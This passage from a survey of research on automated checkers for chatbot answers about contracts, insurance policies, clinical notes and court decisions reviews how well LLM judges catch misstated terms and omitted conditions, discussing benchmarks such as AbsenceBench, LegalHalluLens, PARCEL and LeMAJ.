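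Wang and colleagues' results can support the view that language models infer more than a text justifies. Although the direct prompt included an instruction to rely only on the text, the models labelled neutral hypotheses as entailed in 12% to 30% of all examples. They labelled entailed hypotheses as neutral in only 1% to 10%. The original ContractNLI labels are more lenient, but untrained models still classified many hypotheses marked "not found" in that dataset as entailed or contradicted.

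*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) suggests where such assumptions may come from. Six models had to infer the content of a hidden clause in 119 recent contracts. They were right 87% of the time overall, and 93.6% when the clause matched the usual default. A checker that filled gaps this way would accept standard terms that a contract lacks.

The results can also support the view that strict logic is the wrong standard, because contracts depend on shared assumptions. Wang and colleagues note that people normally understand a contractual duty to exclude illegal conduct, even if the contract doesn't mention it, whereas a solver must be given a formula for this. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) shows that ContractNLI's original labels follow a looser standard. A rule learned from them counts a paraphrase as entailed, so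 "oral or written form" supports a hypothesis about verbally conveyed information. A checker that followed the strict labels would reject about a third of the hypotheses that the original annotators accepted.

Neither set of labels establishes how lawyers read contracts. Paralegals reviewed ContractNLI's hypotheses, but a computational linguist made the final decisions on the labels, and a logician made them for the relabelled set.

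For insurance answers, the kind of assumption a checker makes probably matters more than how many there are. Knowing that speech is a form of disclosure helps the checker understand the document, whereas guessing from what other insurers do adds evidence that the document lacks. An answer that says there is no exclusion is unsupported under either view, because the clause explicitly states the exclusion.

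Wang and colleagues propose letting a person make such decisions. When the verdict is neutral, a solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change it, and a lawyer could accept or reject them. For the answer that no exclusion applies, the missing assumption would be that the home had not been empty for more than 30 days in a row. The researchers have not yet tested the idea with lawyers.

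## Detecting conditions that an answer leaves out

Most checkers take each claim in the answer and look for it in the source document. If the answer leaves out a condition, such as an exclusion, the checker has no claim to look up. Some researchers even instruct a judge not to count omissions as errors, as Liu and colleagues did in their prompt for gpt-6-sol.

Whether a support check can still catch the omission depends on what the remaining sentences say. Suppose a customer asks whether the policy covers a burst pipe. Both of these answers leave out the exclusion for empty homes:

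- "Yes, if you report the damage within 14 days."
- "You must report the damage within 14 days."

The answer that begins with "Yes" is the no-exclusion answer. It is false, and a checker could in principle catch it by comparing the promise in it with the whole policy. The answer that begins with "You must" is true, so even a perfect check of its claims would accept it. But a customer back from six weeks abroad would probably take it to mean that reporting promptly is enough. Catching this error requires a completeness check, which starts from what the document says and tests whether the answer includes it.

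### How often models drop qualifications

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped a quantity or a reference to the people studied, restated a past-tense result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. In one example, a trial found that two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group but left out the doses and the 26-week period.

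Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of Llama 3.3's. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies generally increased the number of summaries with broad conclusions. ChatGPT-4o's count rose to 80 and DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in experts' summaries.

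These rates overstate how often models drop conditions. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a broader claim, but removes no condition, and many readers would consider it harmless. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may use such general statements too often because they rate these statements as more credible than they are.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how losing context affects decisions. They had language models condense 300 sections of large US companies' quarterly reports to a fixed number of bullet points. Facts that put the headline results in context, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the facts in the originals but only 9% in the summaries. Two other models then judged each company's prospects as good, neutral or bad. Their judgments changed in 31.5% of cases when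 they read GPT-5.4 mini's summary instead of the original, compared with 7.0% when they read the original again.

Putting the missing context back restored the original verdict in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16% to 19% for adding the same number of random or routine facts. Asking for caveats in the summaries cut changed verdicts from 31.5% to 21.2% without making the summaries longer. But these summaries were only about 4% as long as the originals, and transcripts of calls with investors, which were shorter, lost much less context when summarized.

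In medicine, omissions can outnumber unsupported statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements.

### Noticing missing text

Language models can be poor at spotting a deletion even when they are given the complete text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 of 71%.

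For comparison, three of the models had to find lines the researchers had inserted into the poems and code. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Poems, deleted lines | Poems, inserted lines | Code, deleted lines | Code, inserted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 99.5% | 36% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30% | 99.5% | 31% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 99.5% | 29% | 86% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The inserted lines came from material about Harry Potter, and the prompt included this fact, so the lines were easy to spot in a poem or a computer program.

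*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared more closely matched versions of the two kinds of error. Models reviewed 240 answer keys for questions about word meanings. Some keys contained two plausible but wrong entries, and others lacked two correct ones. A small Qwen model caught 71% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% of the missing ones. A Qwen model ten times larger caught 86% and restored 38%, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions per key when nothing was missing.

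Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because of how attention works, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text. Attention can pick out an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing to pick out. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 rose from 67% to 83% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 36% to 52%. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the markers also showed where the lines were missing.

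A short program could solve the whole benchmark by comparing the two texts line by line. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do far better. Finding an omission in a chatbot's answer is a different problem, because an answer rewords a small part of the document and is supposed to leave most of it out.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to checking an answer. Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. An LLM judge then compares the note with the transcript, which is the source document.

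To measure how well judges find omissions, the researchers needed notes where they knew what was missing. Clinicians' existing notes couldn't serve as the standard, because all 98 that the researchers audited differed materially from their transcripts. The researchers therefore used language models to list the facts in each transcript and correct the note against that list. They then made 500 flawed copies of the corrected notes, each with one error. They removed a fact from 298 copies and added or altered something in the other 202. Removing a fact was harder than expected, because about a third of the facts appeared more than once in the same note.

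The researchers tested eight judge designs, which differed in whether the judge checked faithfulness alone or completeness as well, gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and was asked once or eight times. They measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below its corrected version, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. In practice a judge is given only one note, so the last two columns show how often each design flagged notes with an omission and notes without one.

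| Judge design | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness, yes/no, eight times | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness, score, once | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both, yes/no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
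| Both, yes/no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both, score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges in the top half of the table check only faithfulness, not omissions, so their low scores are expected. Those in the bottom half were instructed to look for missing information and still did little better than guessing, which is stronger evidence that these judges have trouble detecting omissions. The best of them, in the last row, has a balanced accuracy of 51% on single notes.

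Rewording the prompts didn't solve the problem either. One judge, which the researchers' company uses in its product, had an instruction not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that line slightly lowered its paired score on omissions, from 0.52 to 0.51. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the score to 0.56, and it then flagged 26% of notes with an omission and 12% of clean ones. The researchers also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. The resulting improvements disappeared on new consultations.

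The judges in these tests were GPT models that answered without extended reasoning. With a large reasoning budget, one judge's paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini judge, which rated each note from 0 to 10 for both faithfulness and completeness, flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 4% of clean ones. The failure on single notes therefore depends partly on the model and its settings, but the Gemini judge was also much better at finding added or altered content than omissions.

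People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught a quarter to a third of omissions and about the same share of other errors.

### Listing the facts first

The remedy that partly worked was to turn the open question "Is anything missing?" into a series of specific ones. Fox and colleagues built a procedure with four steps:

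1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second check removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully, partly or not at all in the note.
4. The program flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

For the burst-pipe clause, the list would include the exclusion for empty homes. The judge would then have to check the answer for that exclusion, even though nothing in the answer suggests it.

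GEPA had produced a similar method in a single prompt, which told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note included each one. This prompt did poorly until the researchers let the judge reason. The judge then gave most clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower.

| | Four-step procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
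| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the operator receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

Both methods clearly beat the ordinary judges but still miss most omissions. Their balanced accuracy is about 61% and 65%.

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the procedure, with a separate verdict on each fact but no grading, reached 0.79.

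Averaging those verdicts misses most omissions, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Notes with an omission averaged 93% coverage, and clean notes averaged 95%. On a subset of the notes, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

An operator would still need a separate check for unsupported claims. The average coverage score had a paired discrimination of only 0.66 on added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't remove any of the facts on the list.

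Both methods failed when the note left out the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The four-step procedure flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions can still matter because the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a busy reader might not look. This is probably a smaller problem for a chatbot's answer of three or four sentences, since a customer is likely to read all of it.

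The error rates also changed on real notes. The researchers tested both methods on 261 notes from three commercial scribes, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The four-step procedure flagged 52% of those 87 and 22% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85% and 44%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier review missed. Lowering the single prompt's threshold brought its rates to 32% and 5%. The four-step procedure named the confirmed missing fact in 34 of the 45 notes it flagged that had a confirmed omission.

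Fox and colleagues designed the four-step procedure and have a commercial interest in these results, since they build evaluation tools at a company called Composo. The procedure also resembles the way they built the test, since both start by listing facts from the transcript, and the same model made both lists. They chose the rules for flagging notes after seeing some of the results. A doctor who didn't know which method had given which verdict agreed with the procedure in all ten disputed cases, but that doctor is one of the paper's authors. The researchers have released the test notes, prompts and verdicts, so others can check the results.

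Clinical notes also differ from answers about contracts in what they should include. A note should record nearly everything important in a consultation, so it is reasonable to check it against a general list of important facts. An answer about a contract should include only what is relevant to the question, so an answer about a burst pipe should leave out the insurance policy's rules on theft, however important they are.

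### Deciding which omissions matter

Completeness scores usually avoid this problem by starting from a reference answer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *INSEva*, use one in their Chinese benchmark of 38,704 insurance questions and tasks, about 3,000 of which call for a written answer. A language model splits the reference answer into at most 20 statements and checks whether each one appears in the chatbot's answer:

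completeness = reference statements found in the answer / all reference statements.

INSEva also scores faithfulness, the share of the answer's own claims that are supported. For the burst-pipe question, a reference answer might contain three statements: the policy covers burst pipes, the customer must report within 14 days, and the home must not have been empty for more than 30 days in a row. An answer that leaves out only the last statement would score 67% for completeness, the same as an answer that leaves out only one of the others.

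The models that scored highest on one measure tended to score lower on the other. Doubao 1.5 scored 87% on faithfulness and 82% on completeness, while the reasoning model QwQ scored 74% and 89%. INSEva recommends putting faithfulness first because invented terms could lead customers into bad decisions. That is sensible, but a completely faithful answer such as "You must report the damage within 14 days" could also lead to a bad decision if it leaves out a condition.

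Completeness seems harder to score automatically than faithfulness. On 392 answers, INSEva's faithfulness scores correlated at 0.74 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.56 for its completeness scores. Fox and colleagues cite a study of medical chatbots in which LLM judges of completeness did at best slightly better than chance.

A reference answer specifies which facts matter, but a live chatbot doesn't have one for each new question. Checking an answer for every fact in the document would produce too many false alarms. Fox and colleagues tried a simple method that listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that left one out. It flagged 98.7% of the clean notes. Even in the four-step procedure, extending the rule from critical facts to the next grade down raised detection to 59% but also raised false alarms to 36%.

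Lin and colleagues used doctors' past summaries to learn which information matters. For 5,000 hospital admissions, they had a language model label which sentences in the patient's record the doctor's summary had covered. They then trained a smaller model to predict these labels for new patients. Their system, OmitEHR, takes the 100 sentences that the smaller model predicts a doctor would be most likely to include and has an LLM judge check whether an AI-written summary covers them.

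Two doctors reviewed the ten strongest candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which system had chosen them. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 of OmitEHR's candidates per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance. OmitEHR cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. An insurer could try the same approach with its staff's past answers, though the model would also learn to ignore any exclusion that staff often forgot to mention.

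*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) offers another way to test whether an answer contains a fact that someone has already chosen, using a measure much like Bouke's probability gap. It changes that fact in the source, instead of removing the source, and measures how much less probable the answer becomes.

If the exclusion for an empty home were changed from 30 days to 60, an answer that states the original exclusion correctly should become less probable, while the probability of an answer that omits it should hardly change. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, including 24 in which the missing fact was a qualification, the method reached an AUROC of 0.76–0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best method that used only the text. But part of the signal came from wording alone. After the researchers subtracted the effect of harmless paraphrases, the AUROC of a simpler version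 fell from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62.

Choosing the facts is easier in one respect for an insurance policy than for a consultation, because the same policy applies to thousands of customers. An insurer could have a lawyer list the conditions and exclusions for each type of cover and reuse the list. When a customer asks about burst pipes, the checker would look in the answer for everything on the burst-pipe list. It would probably flag some answers for leaving out an exclusion that doesn't affect the customer.

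## How well misstated terms are caught in contracts, court decisions and insurance policies

Studies of legal documents measure how often a model misstates a term when it works from a document, and how often a checker notices the error. The misstatement rate suggests how badly an operator needs a checker, but only the detection rate suggests whether one would help.

### Legal research tools in 2024

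By 2023, companies that sell research tools to lawyers were making strong promises about AI, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools with more than 200 questions about US law and reviewed the answers by hand. Each tool retrieves legal documents and writes an answer from them, as an insurer's chatbot might do with a policy.

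The AI legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of them accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately, and Ask Practical Law AI, from Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is wrong about the law or cites a source that doesn't support it (misgrounding). Their measure therefore combines factuality with faithfulness to the source. In one exchange, Lexis+ AI relied on a real case that described a legal test for abortion restrictions, but the Supreme Court had since overruled that test. A checker that had only the cited case might accept the answer, even though a lawyer would need to know it is wrong.

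The rates are more than two years old and are probably a poor guide to current tools, but one of the causes suggested by Magesh and colleagues may still affect them. A model has usually been trained on far more text about a general rule than about a special rule that applies only under certain conditions, so it may follow the general rule instead of the retrieved document. A model could make the same mistake with an unusual exclusion in an insurance policy.

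### Clauses extracted from 510 contracts

Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, measured errors on a much larger scale using CUAD, a public dataset of 510 commercial contracts. Experts had marked more than 13,000 passages in these contracts under 41 headings, such as caps on liability, non-compete clauses and notice periods. Four models read each contract three times. For every heading, a model either returned the relevant passages or reported that the contract had none, which produced 249,252 decisions.

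The models reported a clause in 8% to 19% of cases where the experts had marked nothing, and missed 5% to 18% of the clauses the experts had marked. When a model found a marked clause, an LLM judge compared the model's version with the experts' passage. The table gives the share of versions the judge rejected.

| Model | Amounts and limits | Duties and rights | Names and governing law | Dates and periods | All clauses |
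|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 67% | 36% | 30% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 65% | 44% | 30% | 52% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) | 67% | 69% | 39% | 29% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 74% | 74% | 47% | 35% | 57% |

All four models did much worse on amounts and duties than on dates. Yadav and Gurugubelli point out that duties leave more room for error, because a duty can have a trigger, an exception and a limit on its scope, while a date is often a single value. They suggest that models get amounts wrong by filling in typical figures, such as a $5 million cap on liability, even when told to use only the contract, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

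The overall figures of 51% to 57% don't mean that the models misstated half the terms. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the heading, the model's version and the experts' passage, but not the contract. It was told to require the same conditions and exceptions in both texts. The models were told to return every relevant passage, including exceptions and cross-references, so a model could fail by quoting more of the contract than the experts had marked.

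An expert might mark only the first half of the burst-pipe clause, up to "within 14 days", while a model returns the whole sentence. A judge that followed these rules would reject the model's version for containing an extra condition, even though it is better than the expert's.

Yadav and Gurugubelli acknowledge as a limitation that nobody compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts. The judge also labelled 62% to 71% of its rejections "scope", which its prompt does not define. Some of these are probably serious errors, but others may only be disagreements about where a quotation should start and end. The rates for invented and missed clauses are more reliable because they depend on the experts' markings, not on the judge.

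### Dropped conditions and added ones

The judge used separate labels for missing and extra conditions. Yadav and Gurugubelli turn these labels into a Risk Direction Index:

index = (percentage of rejections for an extra condition − percentage for a missing condition) / 100

A negative index means a model mostly drops conditions, and a positive one means it mostly adds them. The judge rejected 52% of the clauses from each of Qwen3 and GPT-5.2, but Qwen3 scored −0.202 and GPT-5.2 scored +0.161. Llama 3.3 also mostly dropped conditions (−0.190), while Gemini 3 Flash was close to balanced (−0.024).

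For Qwen3, 23.7% of the rejections were for a missing condition. That is about 12% of all the marked clauses it found, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 added a condition in about 11% of the clauses it found, and Qwen3 in about 2%.

The figures for dropped conditions are more believable, because the experts' passage contains the condition and the model's version should too. The figures for added conditions are doubtful. Yadav and Gurugubelli describe GPT-5.2 as inventing conditions, but it may just be quoting more of the contract. A judge without access to the contract can't distinguish an invented condition from a real one in the sentence after the experts' passage.

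One recommendation is to use a model with a positive index for compliance work, since a reviewer can see an added condition and reject it. This makes sense for a lawyer who has the contract open, but an insurance customer may believe the added condition.

### Nine questions about a hospital policy

*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* includes a small test in which seven models from 2024 and early 2025 read a simplified Chubb insurance policy that pays a cash benefit for hospital stays. Each model answered each of nine questions ten times, all about whether the policy covered a particular case. Five of the models got the same seven questions right every time and the same two wrong.

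One of those two questions was about an exclusion for injuries that arise "directly or indirectly" out of service in the police. The customer was a police officer whose son had bitten him on the ankle. The bite had nothing to do with police work, so the policy covers it. Six of the seven models got this wrong in all ten attempts, while o1-preview usually got it right. When the models got it wrong, they seem to have applied the exclusion to police officers in general, which makes the policy look stricter than it is.

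In the other question, the customer had punched his own face to show off to friends. The policy covers only sickness and accidental injury, so the answer is no, but even o1-preview was right only once in ten attempts. This is weaker evidence of a misreading, because the prompt told the models to assume that the customer met every condition the question didn't mention. A model could reasonably have taken that to include the requirement that the injury be accidental.

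*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* also had models rewrite policies as computer programs, which makes the models' misreadings easier to see. In some attempts, DeepSeek-R1 joined the Chubb exclusions with "and" instead of "or". Those programs would deny coverage to an injured skydiver only if the skydiver was also at least 80 years old.

A real student health plan gave a clearer example of a dropped condition. Its fertility cover requires women aged 39 and over to have had a hormone test within the past six months, and a separate rule on test results changes at 40. One of GPT-4o's programs for this cover kept the change at 40 but left out the six-month requirement, while a program by OpenAI's o1 included both. Over five attempts, GPT-4o's programs were right on 56% of test cases and o1's on 95%.

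### Missing points in answers about contracts

In answers to open questions about contracts, omissions seem to be far more common than false statements. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) collected lawyers' reviews of answers that a language model had written about leases, supplier agreements and other contracts. The lawyers split each answer into separate points and added any important points it had left out. Of the resulting 2,144 points, they labelled 901 correct, 362 irrelevant and 24 incorrect, and the other 857 were missing from the answers.

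Many of the missing points were probably useful details whose absence misled nobody, but others could matter a great deal. For example, one answer about payment terms correctly gave the 45-day deadline for invoices but didn't mention that the supplier could suspend its services if the customer paid late.

### A model that debates its own extractions

The remaining studies concern how well checkers notice errors. In a second experiment, Yadav and Gurugubelli had Gemma 4, a small open model, extract clauses from 120 of the CUAD contracts and then debate the results with itself. One copy, the skeptic, questioned each extraction, and another defended it with exact quotations from the contract. A third searched the contract independently, and a fourth made the final decision. Two more copies stepped in if the first extraction came from the wrong clause or the debate deadlocked.

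For clauses about duties, the skeptic in the debate had to check for the errors that matter most in an insurance answer: a lost exception, a lost triggering condition, or a change to a word such as "shall" or "may".

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses reported but not in the contract | 524 | 287 |
| Clauses found but with the wrong content | 642 | 641 |
| Marked clauses missed | 15.8% | 14.4% |

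The debate removed almost half of the invented clauses without causing the model to miss more real ones, but it barely reduced wrong content. Judging by the published rates, the model found about 1,275 marked clauses before the debate and 1,297 after it, and the share of these with wrong content fell from 50% to 49%.

Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute the difference to what the skeptic can check. The skeptic can search for a clause and find that the contract has none, but when the clause is there, the skeptic tends to read it the same way as the model that extracted it. The skeptic and the defender also debated very little. They eventually agreed in 99.94% of cases, and 88% of the discussions finished after one round.

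The measure of wrong content may have hidden some improvement. The same strict judge scored the results, and if many of its rejections were about the length of a quotation, debate could not have fixed them. On duties, the Risk Direction Index moved from −0.078 to −0.014, but either fewer missing conditions or more added ones could have caused that.

### Altered conditions in court decisions

Checkers did much better on claims about court decisions. When lawyers cite a case, they often add a few words in parentheses to explain what the court decided. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used a language model to write such explanations for 85 decisions of New York's highest court, and then to alter them. Their benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 claims, of which a quarter are supported by the decision, half are contradicted by it and a quarter are not found in it. Seven models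 read each decision in full and chose one of these three verdicts for each claim.

| How the claim was altered | Correct verdict | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Condition reversed ("admissible if" became "admissible regardless of") | Contradicted | 97% |
| Outcome reversed | Contradicted | 96% |
| Name replaced with another from the decision | Contradicted | 91% |
| Majority's view credited to a dissenting judge, or the reverse | Contradicted | 86% |
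| Plausible detail added | Not found | 81% |
| Court said to have declined an argument that it never discussed | Not found | 80% |
| Precedent added that the decision doesn't cite | Not found | 72% |

On average, the models correctly labeled 79% of all the "not found" claims. They called 5% "contradicted", which would still have flagged them, and accepted 15% as supported. If "contradicted" and "not found" both count as unsupported, the models caught about 92% of the unsupported claims and accepted 98% of the supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 95%. The best systems reach only about 80% on LLM-AggreFact, which suggests that PARCEL's artificial errors are easier to spot than most of the errors there.

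The 97% for reversed conditions probably says little about dropped ones. Here are two false answers about the burst-pipe clause:

- "We cover damage from a burst pipe, no matter when you report it."
- "We cover damage from a burst pipe."

The answer with "no matter when" mentions reporting, so a checker can find the 14-day limit by looking up what the clause says about reporting. The shorter answer doesn't mention reporting, so a checker has less reason to look for the limit, and LLM judges were poor at noticing omissions in clinical notes.

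None of PARCEL's alterations simply leaves out a condition. The benchmark may even give a checker a higher score for ignoring omissions, because its supported claims summarize a long decision in a few words and so must often leave out limits on what the court held.

### Which model wrote the claims

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall accuracy on PARCEL, at 97%, two percentage points ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking. It is also the only model Demir and Canbaz name in their description of how they built the dataset, for which it collected real examples from lawyers' briefs. They don't say which model wrote and altered the claims. If Gemini 3 Flash did, it may have had an advantage, because the labels reflect what was intended when the claims were written, and it would probably interpret the decision the same way when checking the claims as when writing them.

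The results are consistent with that suspicion but don't settle it. Gemini 3 Flash correctly labelled 95% of the claims that were not found, while the other six models correctly labelled between 45% and 86%. Gemini had no such lead on contradicted claims. When a claim credited the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or a dissenting judge's view to the majority, Gemini was right 86% of the time and GLM-4.7 was right 98% of the time.

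Demir and Canbaz report no human check of the finished labels except a review of the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. One of these claims described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cites only the section number of the traffic law that makes this a crime. Most models linked the section number to that crime and marked the claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the description isn't in the decision.

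That label seems too strict, because knowing what a cited law covers is part of understanding the decision. If an insurance policy cited a statute by number, a checker following this standard would reject good explanations of the policy.

### Flaws planted in contracts

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) reports that a construction contract without a waiver of consequential damages once cost the builder $14.5 million, more than 20 times its fee. The paper's benchmark, CLAUSE, measures how well models detect such flaws in the contract itself, which is a different task from checking a chatbot's answer.

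Gemini 2.0 Flash edited contracts from the CUAD and ContractNLI datasets to create more than 7,500 flawed versions. Some edits made a contract contradict itself, and others made it conflict with the law. Each edit used one of five methods, including vague wording, inconsistent terms and removing important text. Three language-processing researchers reviewed a quarter of the edits and accepted 98.6% of those they reviewed.

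In the simplest test, four models answered yes or no when asked whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The table covers the CUAD contracts in which removing text had created an internal conflict. The last column is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Choudhury and colleagues report. Those figures imply that about half of the contracts in the test had no planted flaw.

| Model | Flawed contracts flagged | Other contracts flagged |
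|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 68% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 81% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash caught nearly every flawed contract only because it flagged nearly every contract. None of the models did better than guessing, and two did considerably worse. Real contracts contain inconsistencies of their own, so a model may sometimes be right to flag an unedited one. That could explain scores near chance, but not why two models flagged unedited contracts more often than flawed ones.

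The question was also extremely broad, while a checker that compares one claim with a policy has a much narrower task. All four models are now old. In a harder test, the models had to find and explain each flaw. Giving them one worked example made them miss fewer flaws but report more that weren't there. LLM judges show the same trade-off when a prompt makes them stricter. When a flaw broke a law, the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time.

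### Entailment models on leases

In *HalluGraph*, Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025) tested general checkers on answers about contracts. They produced 550 question-answer pairs from 25 commercial leases, and made false versions of the answers by swapping names or adding contradictions such as inconsistent calculations. An ordinary entailment model separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.92, while BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, scored 0.60. On a similar set of questions about court opinions, the entailment model scored 0.69 and BERTScore 0.54.

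HalluGraph, their own method, scored 0.94 on leases and 0.84 on court opinions. It turns the document and the answer into networks of entities (such as people, amounts and dates) and the relations between them. The score combines E, the share of the answer's entities that also appear in the document or the question, with R, the share of its relations that do:

score = α × E + (1 − α) × R

The weight α is usually about 0.7. Every entity in the 30-day answer to the burst-pipe question, including "30 days", appears in the clause, so E is 1. If one of the answer's four relations is wrong, R is 0.75, and with α at 0.7 the score is still 0.925.

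An answer that states the reporting deadline but leaves out the empty-home exclusion could still score a perfect 1. Noël and colleagues prove that an answer scores 1 on both measures whenever its whole network fits inside the network of the document and question, and they present this as a guarantee that the answer is grounded. The answer's network can still fit without the exclusion, because leaving something out adds nothing that the clause lacks.

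The entailment model's score of 0.92 may also not hold for more difficult legal wording. A changed legal condition is much harder to detect than a swapped company name. Brackin cites a model trained on two general entailment datasets, on which such models score above 90%. In a 2023 competition, that model was only 66% accurate on questions about statute law.

None of these studies directly tests how well checkers detect a missing or altered exception. Such a test would take correct answers about insurance policies, leases or terms of service, remove or change one exception in each, and count how often MiniCheck, Vectara's HHEM or an LLM judge flagged the error. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) assesses answers about leases more fully than most, by their conclusion, their supporting evidence and whether the system should have answered at all, but it does not measure how well separate checkers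 detect a missing exception.

### How closely LLM judges agree with lawyers

Enguehard and colleagues compared how LLM judges and lawyers assessed answers about contracts. Their own judge, LeMAJ, works much as the lawyers did, splitting an answer into points, labeling each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and listing any important points the answer left out. They also tested ready-made judges from DeepEval, an open-source toolkit. All the judges used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none had a reference answer.

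The ready-made judges' scores had little or no correlation with the lawyers' ratings of correctness. For DeepEval's hallucination score, the correlation was 0.08 on Robin AI's own contracts and zero on a set of public ones. Its general correctness score did no better. LeMAJ's correlation was 0.26 on Robin AI's contracts and 0.70 on the public ones.

Some of the difference between 0.26 and 0.70 may come from the data. More than 90% of the models' answers were fully correct, which leaves few errors for a judge to find and makes the correlation unstable. For the public contracts, the researchers wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong answers themselves and added them to 150 from a model. Deliberate errors may be easier to recognise, and having more errors gives a good judge more chances to agree with the lawyers.

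LeMAJ matched the lawyers' ratings of correctness for 95% of the answers about the company's contracts, but a judge that called every answer fully correct would have matched more than 90%. Robin AI sells software for working with contracts, so its researchers had a commercial interest in the comparison.

LeMAJ's most common mistake was accepting points that weren't detailed enough, which accounted for 90 of the 212 labelling errors the researchers analysed. They don't report how many of those points had lost a condition, but a judge that accepts points with too little detail is likely to accept some with a missing condition. A smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, labelled nothing as incorrect until the researchers trained it for the task or gave it a different prompt.

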